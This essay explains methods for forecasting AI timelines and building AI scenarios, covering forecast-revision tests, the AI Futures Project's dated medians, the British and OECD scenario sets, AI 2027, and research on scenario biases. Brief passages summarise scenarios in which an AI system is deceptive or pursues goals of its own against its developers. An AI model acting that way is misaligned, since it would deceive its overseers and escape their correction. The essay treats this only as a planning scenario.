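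If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Since *q* must equal *p* on average, this difference must average zero. In the example of the fast and slow worlds, the movement and the fall in uncertainty both average 0.095 for the question about 2035.

Suppose a forecaster's probability for AGI by 2035 goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3, up to 0.6 again and then to 0.4. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04, for a total movement of 0.31. Her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, so she seems to keep changing her mind without learning anything.

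But one path proves nothing, because the two quantities need to match only on average, and a careful forecaster can meet strong evidence that points in opposite directions. For a question that starts at 0.3, total movement should average 0.21 by the time the answer is known. Augenblick and Rabin's formula shows that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.5. Her total will be 0.67 if AGI arrives by 2035 and she moves straight from 0.4 to 1, or 0.47 if it doesn't and she moves straight to 0. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the movement across all the questions adds up to at least 3, which would take about ten paths like this one.

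The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier information would produce this excess movement. Prices on a large sports-betting market came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

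A forecaster who responds consistently to the wrong evidence can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The test also requires probabilities, but most published AGI series consist of medians. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person if nobody knows how uncertain that person was. Medians are no easier to judge, as the ten-year jump in the earlier example shows.

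### Two forecasters who published their revisions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI, with reasons for many of the changes. The table covers the changes from 2023 to January 2026.

| When | Forecaster | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2050 to 2038 | Doesn't remember exactly; probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and Cotra's own revision |
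| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | Doesn't remember; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early versions of the group's model; high RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Results of the group's model |
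| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results of a new model |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to end of 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |

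A forecast date can change because of new evidence, a revised model, a revised definition or the passage of time, but only a change caused by new evidence reflects something learned about AI. From December 2024, Lifland cited the group's own model as a reason for every change. Some of those changes also reflected new data, but part of the July 2025 change came from correcting errors in the model. It would therefore be wrong to treat the whole two-year change as a sign that AI was slowing down.

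Neither man lists elapsed time as a reason, though it probably mattered. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. In between, he kept it at 2027 for more than two years. Time alone should have pushed his median later, and his published reasons don't show whether he saw enough evidence of fast progress to cancel that out or just didn't make the adjustment.

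The 2026 revisions are harder to follow because the milestone keeps changing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In November, their headline forecast was for a more demanding milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, which both now thought likely in 2027.

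The group also changed what its forecasts assume. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that some forecasters had been assuming no deliberate slowdown of AI, although the group's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for one. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed no slowdown. For forecasters who had previously allowed for one, this change alone would make their dates earlier. In the same update, the group added two new methods for forecasting the Automated Coder, yet its dates hardly changed. A small overall change can therefore hide several larger ones that cancel out.

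Both men moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. We can't use Augenblick and Rabin's test to judge whether these reversals were overreactions, because the forecasts are medians for different milestones under different assumptions. The test would require each forecaster's probabilities for the same event by the same date, and for many events besides AGI. Forethought notes that Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later since 2023 while Erdil's has moved earlier. One would hope to see such convergence if people with different starting points were learning from the same evidence, though it could also come from copying.

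### A median that moved later while scores rose

Metaculus has a separate question about the first "weakly general AI", which sets an easier standard than its main AGI question. In 2025 and 2026 the median forecast for this easier question moved later, even though AI systems were improving quickly on most benchmarks. The later median can be consistent with that progress because the question depends on four specific tasks. A single system must pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in difficult sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play.

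Forecasters may learn little from better scores in research mathematics or programming about when one system will do all this. Some may think current systems are nearly good enough and the obstacle is that nobody has much reason to run these particular tests. Better models wouldn't change such a forecaster's estimate much. If she gives a 3% chance each month that someone will run the tests successfully, her median date will stay about 23 months away, so it will move one month later with each month that passes without a success.

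Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so its median may also have moved because different people took part, even if nobody changed their mind. People can read the same question differently, too. The AI Futures Project says that when Kokotajlo answered a Metaculus question in 2018 about human-machine parity, he had something close to top-expert-dominating AI in mind, although the written conditions may be easier to meet. The Metaculus median doesn't come with a breakdown of reasons, so its later date is poor evidence that AI progress slowed.

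### A routine for revising

A forecaster's dated note should give probabilities for two or three fixed years, because these are easier to check for drift than a median. It should also record the definition, the reasons, any assumption about deliberate slowdowns, and the version of any model used. Even Lifland, who has kept a better public record than most forecasters, can't fully explain two changes that together moved his median 15 years earlier.

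The forecaster should then name evidence in advance and write down how it would change her probabilities. Suppose she gives 40% to AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance that an AI system will complete a multiweek software project on its own next year. If she would move to 55% after seeing this, she must move to 25% if it doesn't happen, because the two have to average 40%. If 25% seems much too low, then either 40% is too low or she is overrating the evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI completing this kind of project, or substantially automating more than half of AI research, would be a sign that assumptions behind longer timelines need revising. Planners can also tie actions to such signs.

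People should review their timelines on a schedule rather than whenever exciting news arrives. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project aims for quarterly updates. That seems about right for most people, with an extra review when one of the named events happens. At each review, the forecaster can remove the dates that have passed, then add the new evidence, then change the model and finally change the definition, noting the result after each step. The order affects how much of the total change seems to come from each step, so it should stay the same from one review to the next.

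Some evidence supports frequent reviews. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied almost 500 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. That doesn't show that revising more often makes people more accurate, since skilled forecasters may simply follow the news more closely. Aiming for small changes is also a mistake when the old number was wrong. In that case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving all the way to the new number, even if the change looks inconsistent.

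## How scenarios of AI progress are built

Scenarios describe what a predicted date leaves out, such as who controls the AI, how safe it is and how many people have lost their jobs. The methods for building scenarios come from nuclear strategy and the oil industry.

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote imagined sequences of events to work out how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. He called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film industry. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no record to extrapolate from.

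Around 1970 Pierre Wack brought the technique to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. His team's first scenarios just combined the obvious uncertainties, and he later wrote that managers couldn't base decisions on them. He then began to separate what was really uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. He compared the settled part to a flood on the Ganges, which people downstream can expect within days of heavy monsoon rain upstream. In the oil market, demand was growing fast, and several exporting countries were gaining control of their oil while having little use for more revenue. Wack's team concluded that a sharp price rise was coming and showed Shell's managers what it would mean for them. In late 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. By Wack's own account, the scenarios helped Shell respond faster than its competitors.

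### The standard steps

Methods vary, but most follow roughly the same order. The example here is a health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train.

1. Fix the decision and the horizon. Students who start medical school now will qualify as radiologists around 2040, so the scenarios should reach at least that far.
2. List the forces that could affect the decision, such as how well AI reads scans, who is liable for its mistakes and how many elderly patients there will be.
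3. Keep the forces that are both important and uncertain. The number of elderly patients matters a lot, but demographers can already estimate it well, so it goes into every scenario as background.
4. Define contrasting outcomes for each remaining force and combine them.
5. Remove the combinations that don't make sense.
6. Write a narrative for each combination worth keeping, explaining how the world got there.
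7. Test the plan against each narrative and change it where it fails.

Many exercises keep only two uncertainties, which gives four scenarios on a two-by-two grid. Morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more. The analyst checks every pair of outcomes and discards any combination containing a pair that can't coexist.

### How 32 futures became five

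The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used a version of this method for AI. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it and whether countries cooperate. Each has two extremes, so there are 32 combinations. According to the second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), consistency checks cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

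The consistency checks involve 40 pairs of outcomes (ten pairs of uncertainties, with four combinations each). Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 futures. Suppose a group rules out three pairs: weak AI that people use heavily, unsafe AI that people use heavily, and open access to the best models alongside close international cooperation. Only 15 futures remain. A few judgements can therefore remove more than half the futures, and some of those judgements may be mistaken. For example, a group might rule out heavy use of unsafe AI because nobody thought of a reason for it, such as an arms race in which governments deploy systems they don't fully trust. The 2026 edition includes a scenario of this kind.

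Two of the five winning scenarios concerned very capable AI. In one, developers released unpredictable models openly. In the other, AI spread through the economy before anyone could test it fully. The remaining three covered narrow systems that displaced workers, many moderately capable systems that criminals and hostile states could exploit, and disappointing progress.

Voting on scenarios one at a time doesn't guarantee a diverse set, because two similar favourites can both win. GO-Science later merged the two scenarios about very capable AI, saying they overlapped. But judging by its own scores, they were quite different. Across five scales from 1 to 5, they differed by 11 points in total, and only one of the other nine pairs was further apart. They overlapped mainly in theme, since both dealt with AI that doesn't do what its developers intended.

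### The June 2026 edition

The new edition has six uncertainties because GO-Science separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. The table gives the scores from the scenario narratives. "Distribution" is higher when more companies and countries compete at the frontier and more people can use the best models.

| Scenario (closest earlier one) | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
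|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI Wild West) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score. In both, by about 2030, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. But their economies differ so much that someone who knew when AI would reach this level wouldn't know which one to prepare for. In Augmented Growth, legal limits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, only half of the displaced workers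 find new jobs, and lost spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought to Britain.

GO-Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies. A department can ask how a policy would perform in each scenario, or choose a future it wants and work backwards to the steps that would lead there (backcasting). It can also add a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a safety test that everyone had relied on.

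### The OECD's four paths

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a narrower set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI might be able to do by 2030 and leaves aside most of the social consequences. The researchers started from written evidence and interviews, then used trends in the length of tasks AI can complete to make the scenarios more concrete. For software, they used METR's estimate that the best AI could complete 137-minute tasks half the time, and that this length was doubling every seven months.

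| Path | Assumption about task length | Software tasks completed half the time in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

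These are 24-hour days, so two days means 48 hours of work, more than a week in an office, and 24 days means 576 hours, more than three months of full-time work. The written description of the third path describes shorter tasks, which take a person roughly a month.

The fastest path is very sensitive to its assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only 70 months. Taken literally, the formula gives tasks of unlimited length in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and they stop the projection at tasks one month long because they doubt that task length means much beyond that. They calculate that this scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and that it could take until 2034 if the figure were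 3%.

They also give reasons for and against each path. A stall is plausible because making models larger may bring smaller gains than it used to, and AI research has had long lulls before. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so it would be surprising if researchers found no further improvements by 2030. In favour of continued progress, they cite an estimate that by 2030 companies could carry out training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, though one such run might need 6 gigawatts of power, and all the data centres in the United States together use about 20. Progress might accelerate if AI takes over more of the programming in AI research, unless shortages of computing power or energy hold it back.

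The paper also scores each path on nine human abilities, from language to handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Scores stay there if progress stalls. If it accelerates, they reach 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotics, where they reach 4. The OECD expects this scale to remain useful as AI improves, because human abilities change little. Each path has two variants in which abilities improve unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but can't retain what they learn on the job.

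The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. They expected performance by 2030 to match the two middle paths, but all thought a wide range was plausible. Some took human-level or even superhuman AI by 2030 seriously, while others doubted it would come for decades. Hobbs and colleagues therefore assign no probabilities to the four paths, and conclude that the evidence can't rule any of them out.

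### One story told in detail

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* forwards in time, asking at each stage what would probably happen next. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played the parts of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

In the resulting scenario, AI that writes code speeds up AI research, which produces AIs that are better at research and speed it up further. A race with China then pushes an American company and the US government to keep going despite signs that their AI has goals of its own. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether they decide to slow down.

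A detailed story makes the reasoning easier to check. A reader who doubts that better coding would speed up research that much can see how the rest of the story would change, and people can compare its dated events with what happens. It is also better at showing how one event limits later choices. But it covers only a small part of the range of possible outcomes. Of the five British scenarios, only Take-Off resembles *AI 2027*, with a deceptive AI system, an American lead and China close behind. Someone who planned only around *AI 2027* would be unprepared for a plateau, or for AI that developers keep under control while it destroys millions of jobs.

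The outcome in *AI 2027* depends on one government decision, which makes the scenario useful for thinking about how much that decision matters. The British set leaves out British policy, so it is better for comparing several policies under the same conditions.

### How quickly the sets go out of date

GO-Science warned in its first edition that parts of it might soon become dated, and by June 2026 it had rewritten every scenario. It turned "AI Disappoints" into "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. It reasoned that even if the most advanced abilities took longer to develop, companies could find new ways to use existing models. In the original scenario, AI improved somewhat after the early 2020s and investors started looking for the next big thing. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but a market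 correction in 2028 hurts growth and public opposition limits AI's use.

Some of this change doesn't show in the scores. The score for use fell from 2 in "AI Disappoints" to 1 in "Slow Burn", but a 1 in the new edition still means that people and businesses use AI regularly. A 1 for capability likewise means AI substantially better than today's, so the British set has no true plateau, which the OECD had called plausible only four months earlier. GO-Science sets each scale by what seems plausible for 2030, so the bottom of the scale rises as AI improves, and planners can't compare scores between editions.

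The OECD's lowest path may have gone out of date even faster, at least for software. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. GO-Science reports that METR's estimate had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD paper came out. That is three times the length that the "stalls" path allows for 2030. METR had changed its test suite in the meantime, which raised some older scores by about half, but adjusting for this would raise the "stalls" figure only to 6 or 7 hours. The new estimate also exceeded the OECD's fastest path, which allows just one doubling in the first seven months, though METR's estimates for such long tasks are imprecise.

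This doesn't refute the whole scenario, because the "stalls" path also describes AI that can't learn new skills on the job, loses track of long tasks and copes badly with the physical world. Software tests are weak evidence about some of these limits, and GO-Science itself cautions that METR's figure doesn't imply the same independence in other kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues also note that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. It makes sense for planners to keep a plateau among their scenarios, but for software it should start from what AI can do now.

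One response is to update scenarios continuously. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German "living outlook" that covers the next 36 months, uses AI to monitor the news and human experts to review the results. But GO-Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline, and frequent updates would make that harder because departments can't easily compare plans tested against different versions.

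### Who is in the room

The people who build a set of scenarios partly determine which futures it contains. For its scenarios, the OECD interviewed nine experts in computer science or robotics, eight from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. None worked for a leading AI company, where people might know more about the next models but would also have a commercial interest in how the scenarios portrayed the future. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

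GO-Science consulted more than 70 people from industry, academia and government for its first set of scenarios, but did so quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A research company also asked members of the public about the five scenarios, though the public had no part in choosing them. GO-Science concedes that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

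For the second edition, 13 government bodies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice. Most of the experts came from universities and policy institutes, with one each from Google DeepMind and IBM. None came from a trade union or a Chinese institution, although job losses and competition with China feature in most of the scenarios. A union official might have asked for a scenario in which workers successfully resist automation, and a Chinese researcher might have questioned why the United States holds or shares the lead in 2030 in all five scenarios.

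The British and OECD scenario sets also have some contributors in common. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of GO-Science's 16 outside experts, and the AI Security Institute helped to produce the British edition. Both sets describe AI's abilities in similar terms, including the ability to complete month-long tasks if progress continues. Because of the overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

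GO-Science deliberately included no mostly favourable future in its first set of five scenarios, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would require government action and the set excluded British policy. None of the five scored above 3 for international cooperation. Leaving out favourable futures made the set useful for finding weaknesses in a policy, but less useful for deciding what to aim for. In 2026, GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a better balance of risks and opportunities.

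The revision also dropped other kinds of scenario. The first edition had a scenario with the top score for capability and a 4 for safety. In the second, the only scenario with the top capability score has the lowest score for security, so departments have no case in which extremely capable AI transforms the economy while mostly under control. The first edition also paired very capable AI with low use. In the second, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that adoption of powerful AI could be low because of limited access, law or organisational habits. The slow spread of electricity through factories suggests that the set should include this case.

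Users can narrow a set of scenarios further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for the health service was how Britain would deploy and benefit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. Narrowing the set saves time, but it leaves out the scenario in which the market falls in 2028 and public opposition keeps AI out of some hospitals. A health service that had cut its training places because it expected capable AI would be especially vulnerable in that scenario.

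## Whether scenarios or probabilities serve planners better

Britain's health department had no stated probabilities to guide it when it set aside the two scenarios with weaker AI. GO-Science had declined to estimate how likely each scenario was, arguing that under deep uncertainty nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, so calculating probabilities can't resolve the uncertainty. Forecasters such as Philip Tetlock think planners who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway, in a form nobody can check.

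*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) gives a philosophical argument for GO-Science's position. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so assigning them requires a complete list of what could happen. Unlike a dice player, a government planning for AI doesn't have one, because people will invent things that aren't on the list and change their behaviour in response to events. A forecaster can complete the list by adding "something else", but then has to guess its probability. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the list is easier to complete over a short period, which is why short-range forecasting is often possible where long-range forecasting isn't.

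### What planners gain from scenarios

Scenarios can expose unstated assumptions. A finance ministry might project income tax receipts assuming that wages will keep their present share of national income. If its officials work through the British scenario, in which half the displaced workers find no new job and most profits go abroad, they will notice that the tax base has shrunk, which an accurate probability for AGI by 2035 would not have shown them.

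Scenarios also let people who disagree about the odds plan together. One official may give an AI takeoff a 5% chance and another 50%, but they can still work out what their department would need in the first week. Sarma and colleagues cite war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. A shared scenario gives all participants the same definition and the same amount of warning.

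In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues mainly argue that governments should use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to optimise around. They compare AGI to an invasion of Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events even when they think them unlikely, without first agreeing on a probability. They pick plausible contingencies that would matter a great deal and be hard to handle, especially ones nobody has prepared for. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for an inconvenient future often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners otherwise tend to focus on futures they find comfortable.

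Language models drafted most of the review, which synthesises published work. It does not test whether governments that plan this way do better, so the case for doing so depends on the analogy with defence.

The analogy doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Planners who prepare for a war over Taiwan but not for an asteroid strike have already judged only the war likely enough to prepare for. They must also decide how much to spend. If a precaution costs £10 million a year and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, it is worth buying when the yearly chance of that loss is above 0.1%, and no scenario can show whether it is. Sarma and colleagues concede that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any level of spending. They also list harms from preparing too much, such as rules that favour large companies over start-ups and research that never happens, which are easy to overlook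 because nobody can count them.

### Why a good story seems likely

Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes security planners who have switched from asking how probable an outcome is to imagining what is possible and how bad it would be. It concludes that the switch avoids some errors but leaves planners open to many biases. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is an error because every future that contains both events also contains each one.

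Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, found it among professionals. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them working analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension seem more likely.

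A long AI scenario can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 steps, the chance is about 1%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the whole story will probably happen.

Imagining several futures in detail can inflate the probabilities people assign to all of them. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they imagined specific ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Tetlock thinks this is because open-minded people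 can see merit in too many stories.

Breaking an outcome into parts can be enough to raise people's estimates of its probability. In the early 1990s, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. One group put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

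If a planner gives four mutually exclusive AI futures probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, the total is 130%, and she can divide each by 1.3 to bring it down to 100%. But rescaling doesn't help if one future seems likelier only because its author wrote the best story.

### Experiments with students and with freight planners

Governments and companies have used scenario planning for decades, but it has very little experimental support. Derbyshire and colleagues count 23 ways of constructing scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for earlier experiments on managers' judgement in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) and found three, all with students.

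Two of the three studies contradict each other. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had business students give intervals for quantities in a strategic problem of their choice, such as a company's market share. The students widened their intervals after using scenarios. That would be a useful correction, since people's intervals are usually too narrow, but the experiment had no control group, so the students may have widened them just because they had thought about the problem for longer. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek included a control group in their 1996 study. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities five decades ahead, such as world population or Chicago's murder rate, and those who read scenarios became more confident than those who didn't. The business students knew their subjects better, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers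 also measured different things, and a person could widen an interval while feeling surer of the forecast at its centre.

The third experiment, reported in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), had 252 participants, all graduate students of management. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in another way. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. Their ratings could have risen because the exercise made them feel better about their decisions, even if the decisions were no better.

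Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, with freight executives, government planners and other specialists the agencies had picked. The experts judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, they judged the proposals three times, before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning working with one, and after hearing how the proposals had fared in all of them. In the third workshop, they chose among strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later.

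| Measure | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence at an ocean port (285 judgements) | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Chose the least flexible strategy at a federal agency (351 recommendations) | 65% | 50% |
| Chose the second most flexible strategy | 12% | 23% |
| Chose the most flexible strategy | 7% | 11% |

Average confidence hardly moved, although the port's experts changed almost 70% of their individual judgements. The shift towards flexible strategies is the most encouraging result for advocates of scenarios, because planners need flexibility when they can't predict, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The workshop had no control group, and the questionnaire identified the more flexible strategies, so participants may have guessed what the exercise was meant to teach. Only 27 people made the 351 recommendations, yet the significance test treated each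 recommendation as independent. Nobody will know for decades whether the flexible choices were better, and even then it will be hard to separate good choices from luck.

Working in a single scenario shifted experts' opinions towards the proposals that suited it. After their morning in one scenario, experts at the port had changed 71% of their judgements. Of the changed judgements about proposals their group considered useful in that scenario, 63% had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For proposals the group considered wasteful, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts didn't choose a future that suited them. However, each group's verdict on a proposal included the votes of the people whose opinions had changed, so some of the match between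 verdicts and changes is automatic. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

Researchers disagree about why scenarios work when they do. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy might explain it, because a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem possible to someone whose interval was too narrow. The fallacy would then partly offset overconfidence. He and his critics agree that his 1993 experiments didn't test this directly. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science: A reply*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) cite as evidence against the idea Phadnis's finding that confidence didn't change and their own then-unpublished controlled experiment. Schoemaker objects that Phadnis used a different process. If he is right about the mechanism, planners have reason to be careful with it, because the two biases may differ in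 size.

### Climate scenarios without odds

Climate researchers have argued about the same question for 25 years. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100.

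Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8°C of warming was a remote possibility or a serious risk. He warned that if the experts didn't supply odds, people who knew less would invent their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, and that nobody can rerun history to count how often each path occurs. They thought probabilities from experts would hide the uncertainty behind spurious numbers.

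Also in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval for warming of 1.7–4.9°C. They stated this assumption openly, but it made the result depend on which scenarios the IPCC happened to have written. Ten more high-emission scenarios would have raised the interval even if nothing in the world had changed.

RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways in a later set, was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy. But it was the only one of the four that assumed no such policy, and many researchers treated it as the default and called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and led to almost 5°C of warming, while the policies then in place pointed to around 3°C. Christopher Schwalm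 and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year because total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1%. That is a good reason to use it for the near term, but matching 15 years of emissions doesn't make it likely for the following 80. In 2021 the IPCC, which still assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, noted that experts considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely.

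Grübler and Nakicenovic had a point in 2001, because there was little evidence to support precise odds for emissions a century ahead. But Schneider was right about how readers would treat scenarios without probabilities. The paper that introduced RCP8.5 described its emissions as "comparatively high" in the title, and people still treated it as the expected future. The verbal warning wasn't enough, and a rough probability might have been harder to ignore.

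British planners could make a similar mistake with GO-Science's AI scenarios. GO-Science reports that commercial and security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption of AI "in most futures". This means most of its scenarios, which it chose for contrast, so it doesn't show that rapid adoption is probable. Elsewhere in its key findings, GO-Science does make forecasts, such as that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, but it doesn't judge how likely the scenarios are.

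### How readers took *AI 2027*

Many news outlets treated *AI 2027* as a prediction, although when it was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

The scenario's form made the mistake easy to make. Its title included a year, which according to Forethought came from a median that Kokotajlo had since revised. Each step was also chosen as what would probably happen next, so it reads like a forecast, even though the whole sequence is much less likely than any one step. Most readers probably didn't read a contrasting scenario with the same care. If they reacted as the port's experts did to a single scenario, many of them moved their views towards it.

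Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues, who warn against fixing on single dates, misstated Kokotajlo's forecast. They write in a footnote that he moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, but the page they cite gives his median at the time of *AI 2027* as 2028. The AI Futures Project published that page to correct this kind of comparison.

In this case the probabilities existed, unlike in the climate dispute, but many readers saw the story without them. An author who wants a scenario read as one possibility should probably put the odds on its first page, for example "we think there is a one in five chance that AI gets this far by the end of 2027". If 2027 passes without such an advance, people may dismiss the authors, as Ord expects, but they could also give them too much credit. Lifland and colleagues now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027.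 If it does, the scenario will look prophetic, even though its authors had thought an arrival in that year less likely than not.

### Scenarios that supply the questions

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine the two approaches in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Planners write several contrasting scenarios and list what they would expect to see within a year or so if the world were heading towards each one. They turn these signs into questions with a deadline and a clear answer, and give them to people with a good forecasting record. Each scenario needs several questions, because no single one can show which future is coming. As forecasts change and answers come in, planners learn which scenario the world is moving towards. The forecasters only have to predict a short way ahead, where their accuracy can be scored.

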